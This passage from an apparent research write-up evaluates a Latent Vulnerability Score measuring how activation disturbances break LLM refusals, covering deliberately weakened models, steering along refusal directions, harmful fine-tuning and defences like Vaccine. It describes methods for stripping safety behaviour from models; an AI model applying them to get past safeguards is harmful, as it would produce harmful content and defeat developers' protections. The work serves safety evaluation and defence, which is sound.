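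The team's Latent Vulnerability Score (LVS) measures how much safety a model loses relative to the size of a disturbance. For prompt $x$, let $y$ be the model's normal answer and $y'$ its answer after someone adds a vector $\delta$ to the activations at layer $\ell$. A separate model gives each answer a harmlessness score $S$, and

$$\text{LVS}_\ell(x)=\frac{\max\left(0,\;S(y)-S(y')\right)}{\log\left(1+\lVert\delta\rVert\right)+\xi}$$

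The constant $\xi$ is 0.0001 and prevents division by zero. An optimiser searches within a fixed size limit for a $\delta$ that makes the model comply. The model's score is the median over the test prompts.

If harmlessness falls by 1 point after a disturbance of length 9, the LVS is 1/ln 10, or 0.43. If the same loss takes a disturbance of length 99, the LVS is 0.22. An elevenfold increase in length only halves the score, so "safety lost per unit of disturbance" is a loose description of it. A model that already gives harmful answers scores near zero because it has no safety to lose, so a low LVS is evidence of robustness only if the model normally refuses harmful requests.

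At the altered layer and the same size limit, LVS was higher in each altered model than in its original: 0.56 against 0.22 for Gemma (2.5 times as high), 0.71 against 0.23 for Llama (3.1 times) and 0.22 against 0.08 for Qwen (2.8 times). A prompt-by-prompt comparison showed a clear difference for Gemma and Llama. For Qwen, the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.10 to 0.22, so the 2.8-fold figure is not reliable.

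The team ran another test with a larger set of requests, limiting each disturbance to 6% of the activation's usual length. They compared the most damaging disturbance the optimiser could find with a random one of the same length. The table shows compliance with 100 harmful requests.

| Model | Targeted, original | Targeted, altered | Random, original | Random, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 3% | 54% | 1% | 0% |
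| Llama 3.2 3B | 9% | 86% | 5% | 1% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 48% | 82% | 12% | 7% |

The random controls show that the altered models fail only when the disturbance points in particular directions. The optimiser had no information about the direction the team used to build the altered models, which makes this test stronger than pushing the activations along that direction.

However, the team knew which layer to examine. The highest scores across all layers for the altered Llama and Qwen were 25.4 and 20.5, both at the embedding layer, before the model has done any processing. The team regards these scores as artefacts. An auditor looking for the highest score in an unfamiliar model could easily report a similar artefact.

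### Ranking the three originals

LVS distinguished each altered model from its original, but the team had trained the altered models to have the kind of weakness that LVS measures. Predicting how fast fine-tuning breaks the safety of the three unaltered models is a harder test.

| Original model | LVS | Compliance after targeted disturbance | Onset, related data | Onset, unrelated data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
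| Gemma 2 2B | 0.22 | 3% | 10.0 steps | 20.0 steps |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.23 | 9% | 16.7 steps | 11.7 steps |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.08 | 48% | 25.0 steps | 18.3 steps |

LVS does not consistently predict how well a model's safety withstands fine-tuning. On the related data, Qwen has the lowest LVS and lasts longest, as expected, but Gemma collapses well before Llama even though their scores are within 0.01 of each other. On the unrelated data, Gemma lasts longest and Llama collapses first.

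The two ways of disturbing the models also give conflicting results. Qwen has the lowest LVS, yet it complied far more often than the others after the larger targeted disturbances. If those disturbances predicted fragility, fine-tuning should have broken Qwen's safety first. On the related data, the models' safety broke in exactly the reverse of the predicted order, though with three models this would happen by chance one time in six.

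Of the original models, Gemma collapsed first on one dataset and last on the other. No score calculated from the aligned model alone could predict both orders.

The team compares LVS only between versions of the same model and warns that its size depends on the scale of a model's activations. They do not claim that it can rank different models. LVS is therefore better suited to checking whether an update has weakened a model than to choosing which of several models to release.

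### Disturbing released models

The altered models show that such a hidden weakness is possible, but not that ordinary training produces it. The team therefore disturbed five released models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 60 harmful requests. Four were aligned, and the fifth, Dolphin, had lost its alignment. In the steering test, the team shifted each model's activations along its own refusal direction, from the harmful side towards the harmless side, by 6% of their usual length.

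| Model | No disturbance | Targeted | Random | Steered | Steered randomly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3% | 2% | 5% | 8% | 2% |
| Llama-3-8B-RR | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | 23% | 15% | 27% | 13% |
| Dolphin-2.9-Llama3-8B | 73% | 92% | 87% | 80% | 83% |

Only Qwen showed a statistically clear difference between targeted steering and steering in a random direction. It complied with 16 requests under targeted steering and 8 under random steering. None of the aligned models complied with nearly as many requests as the altered ones.

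The team did not fine-tune these five models, but other experiments suggest that a model can resist such disturbances and still lose its safety when fine-tuned. The disturbances hardly affected Gemma-2-9B, yet in Lee and colleagues' test it complied with every harmful prompt after LoRA fine-tuning on 10 harmless examples, as did Qwen2.5-7B.

Llama-3-8B-RR is a stronger counterexample. Its developers trained it to divert its activations on harmful requests so that it produces nonsense instead of a useful answer, and it was completely unaffected in this audit. Hossain and colleagues found that after malicious tampering, mostly fine-tuning, RR and another model hardened against activation disturbances refused only about 9% to 13% of harmful requests, compared with 10% for the ordinary Llama-3-8B. These figures come from the most damaging settings that left the models' general abilities largely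 intact, so RR could still take more steps to break than the ordinary model under a milder attack.

A model's resistance to attacks on its activations may predict its resistance to jailbreaks better than its resistance to fine-tuning. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) attacked 65 versions of Llama-3-8B that had undergone training to remove dangerous biological knowledge. Attacks on activations tended to succeed on the same models as attacks through the prompt, while adversarial fine-tuning followed a different pattern. These results concern removed knowledge rather than refusals. The team also attacked nine models related to Llama-3-8B, most of them trained to refuse, but that was too few for a reliable conclusion.

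### Random changes to the weights

An earlier score is computed by changing the weights instead of the activations, which is closer to what fine-tuning does. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, moved the weights of aligned models in random directions. The models stayed safe up to a certain distance and then abruptly became unsafe, a pattern they call a safety basin. Their score, VISAGE, is the share of harmful requests that fail, averaged over these random changes, so a model with a higher score should be harder to make unsafe.

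The test covered two models, each fine-tuned on 10 harmful examples. Llama-2-7B-chat, which scored 85.32, then complied with 85.2% of harmful requests, and Vicuna-7B, which scored 73.26, complied with 89.2%. The higher-scoring model complied less, as predicted, but with only two models this would happen by chance half the time, and both had lost nearly all their safety.

The score also depends heavily on the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the conversation. When Peng and colleagues removed the prompt for one version of Mistral-7B, its VISAGE score fell from 74.11 to 20.78, a drop several times as large as the gap between Llama and Vicuna.

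Random directions may also be the wrong ones to test. Peng and colleagues note that fine-tuning moves a model within a very small part of the weight space, and that a random direction is nearly at right angles to that part. The altered models show a similar problem in activation space, where targeted disturbances revealed a serious weakness after random ones had revealed almost nothing.

### Training models to withstand disturbances

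If sensitivity to small activation shifts makes a model fragile, training it to withstand them should make it less fragile. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) reports that small shifts can trigger unsafe answers even in ordinary aligned models, and proposes adding controlled disturbances during training.

*Vaccine* (2024) applies the idea to harmful fine-tuning. During safety training, it disturbs the model's internal representations and trains the model to stay safe despite this. In its main experiment, the representations of a model trained without these disturbances began to drift sharply after about 1,000 steps of later fine-tuning, around when the model's fit to the safety data worsened. The model trained with disturbances drifted less and kept a better fit.

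*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (Akram, Yenugu and colleagues, 2026) explains why this might work. The training makes the model safe throughout a small region around its usual activations, and the first steps of harmful fine-tuning should move the activations only within that region. The study combined *Vaccine* with Booster, which makes the weights less responsive to simulated harmful updates. Stronger activation disturbances during training generally led to less harmful content after a later attack on Llama-2-7B. But the variant that refused most often, on five of ten test prompts, used Booster alone. With so few prompts and one run per setting, the comparison is very weak evidence either way.

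Larger tests are discouraging. Hossain and colleagues tested T-Vaccine, a later version that disturbs only selected layers, on two Llama models. It reduced their scores on a difficult ten-option exam from 38–46% to 7–9%, no better than guessing, and their average harmfulness after malicious tampering was still at least 0.70 out of 1. These results could mean that resisting small shifts doesn't protect against fine-tuning, or only that fine-tuning soon moves activations beyond the region the training covered. Measuring LVS and onset in the same set of ordinary aligned models, with several fine-tuning datasets, would help decide between these explanations. The fine-tuning part of that test would take very little computation, since the three small originals all collapsed within about 25 steps.
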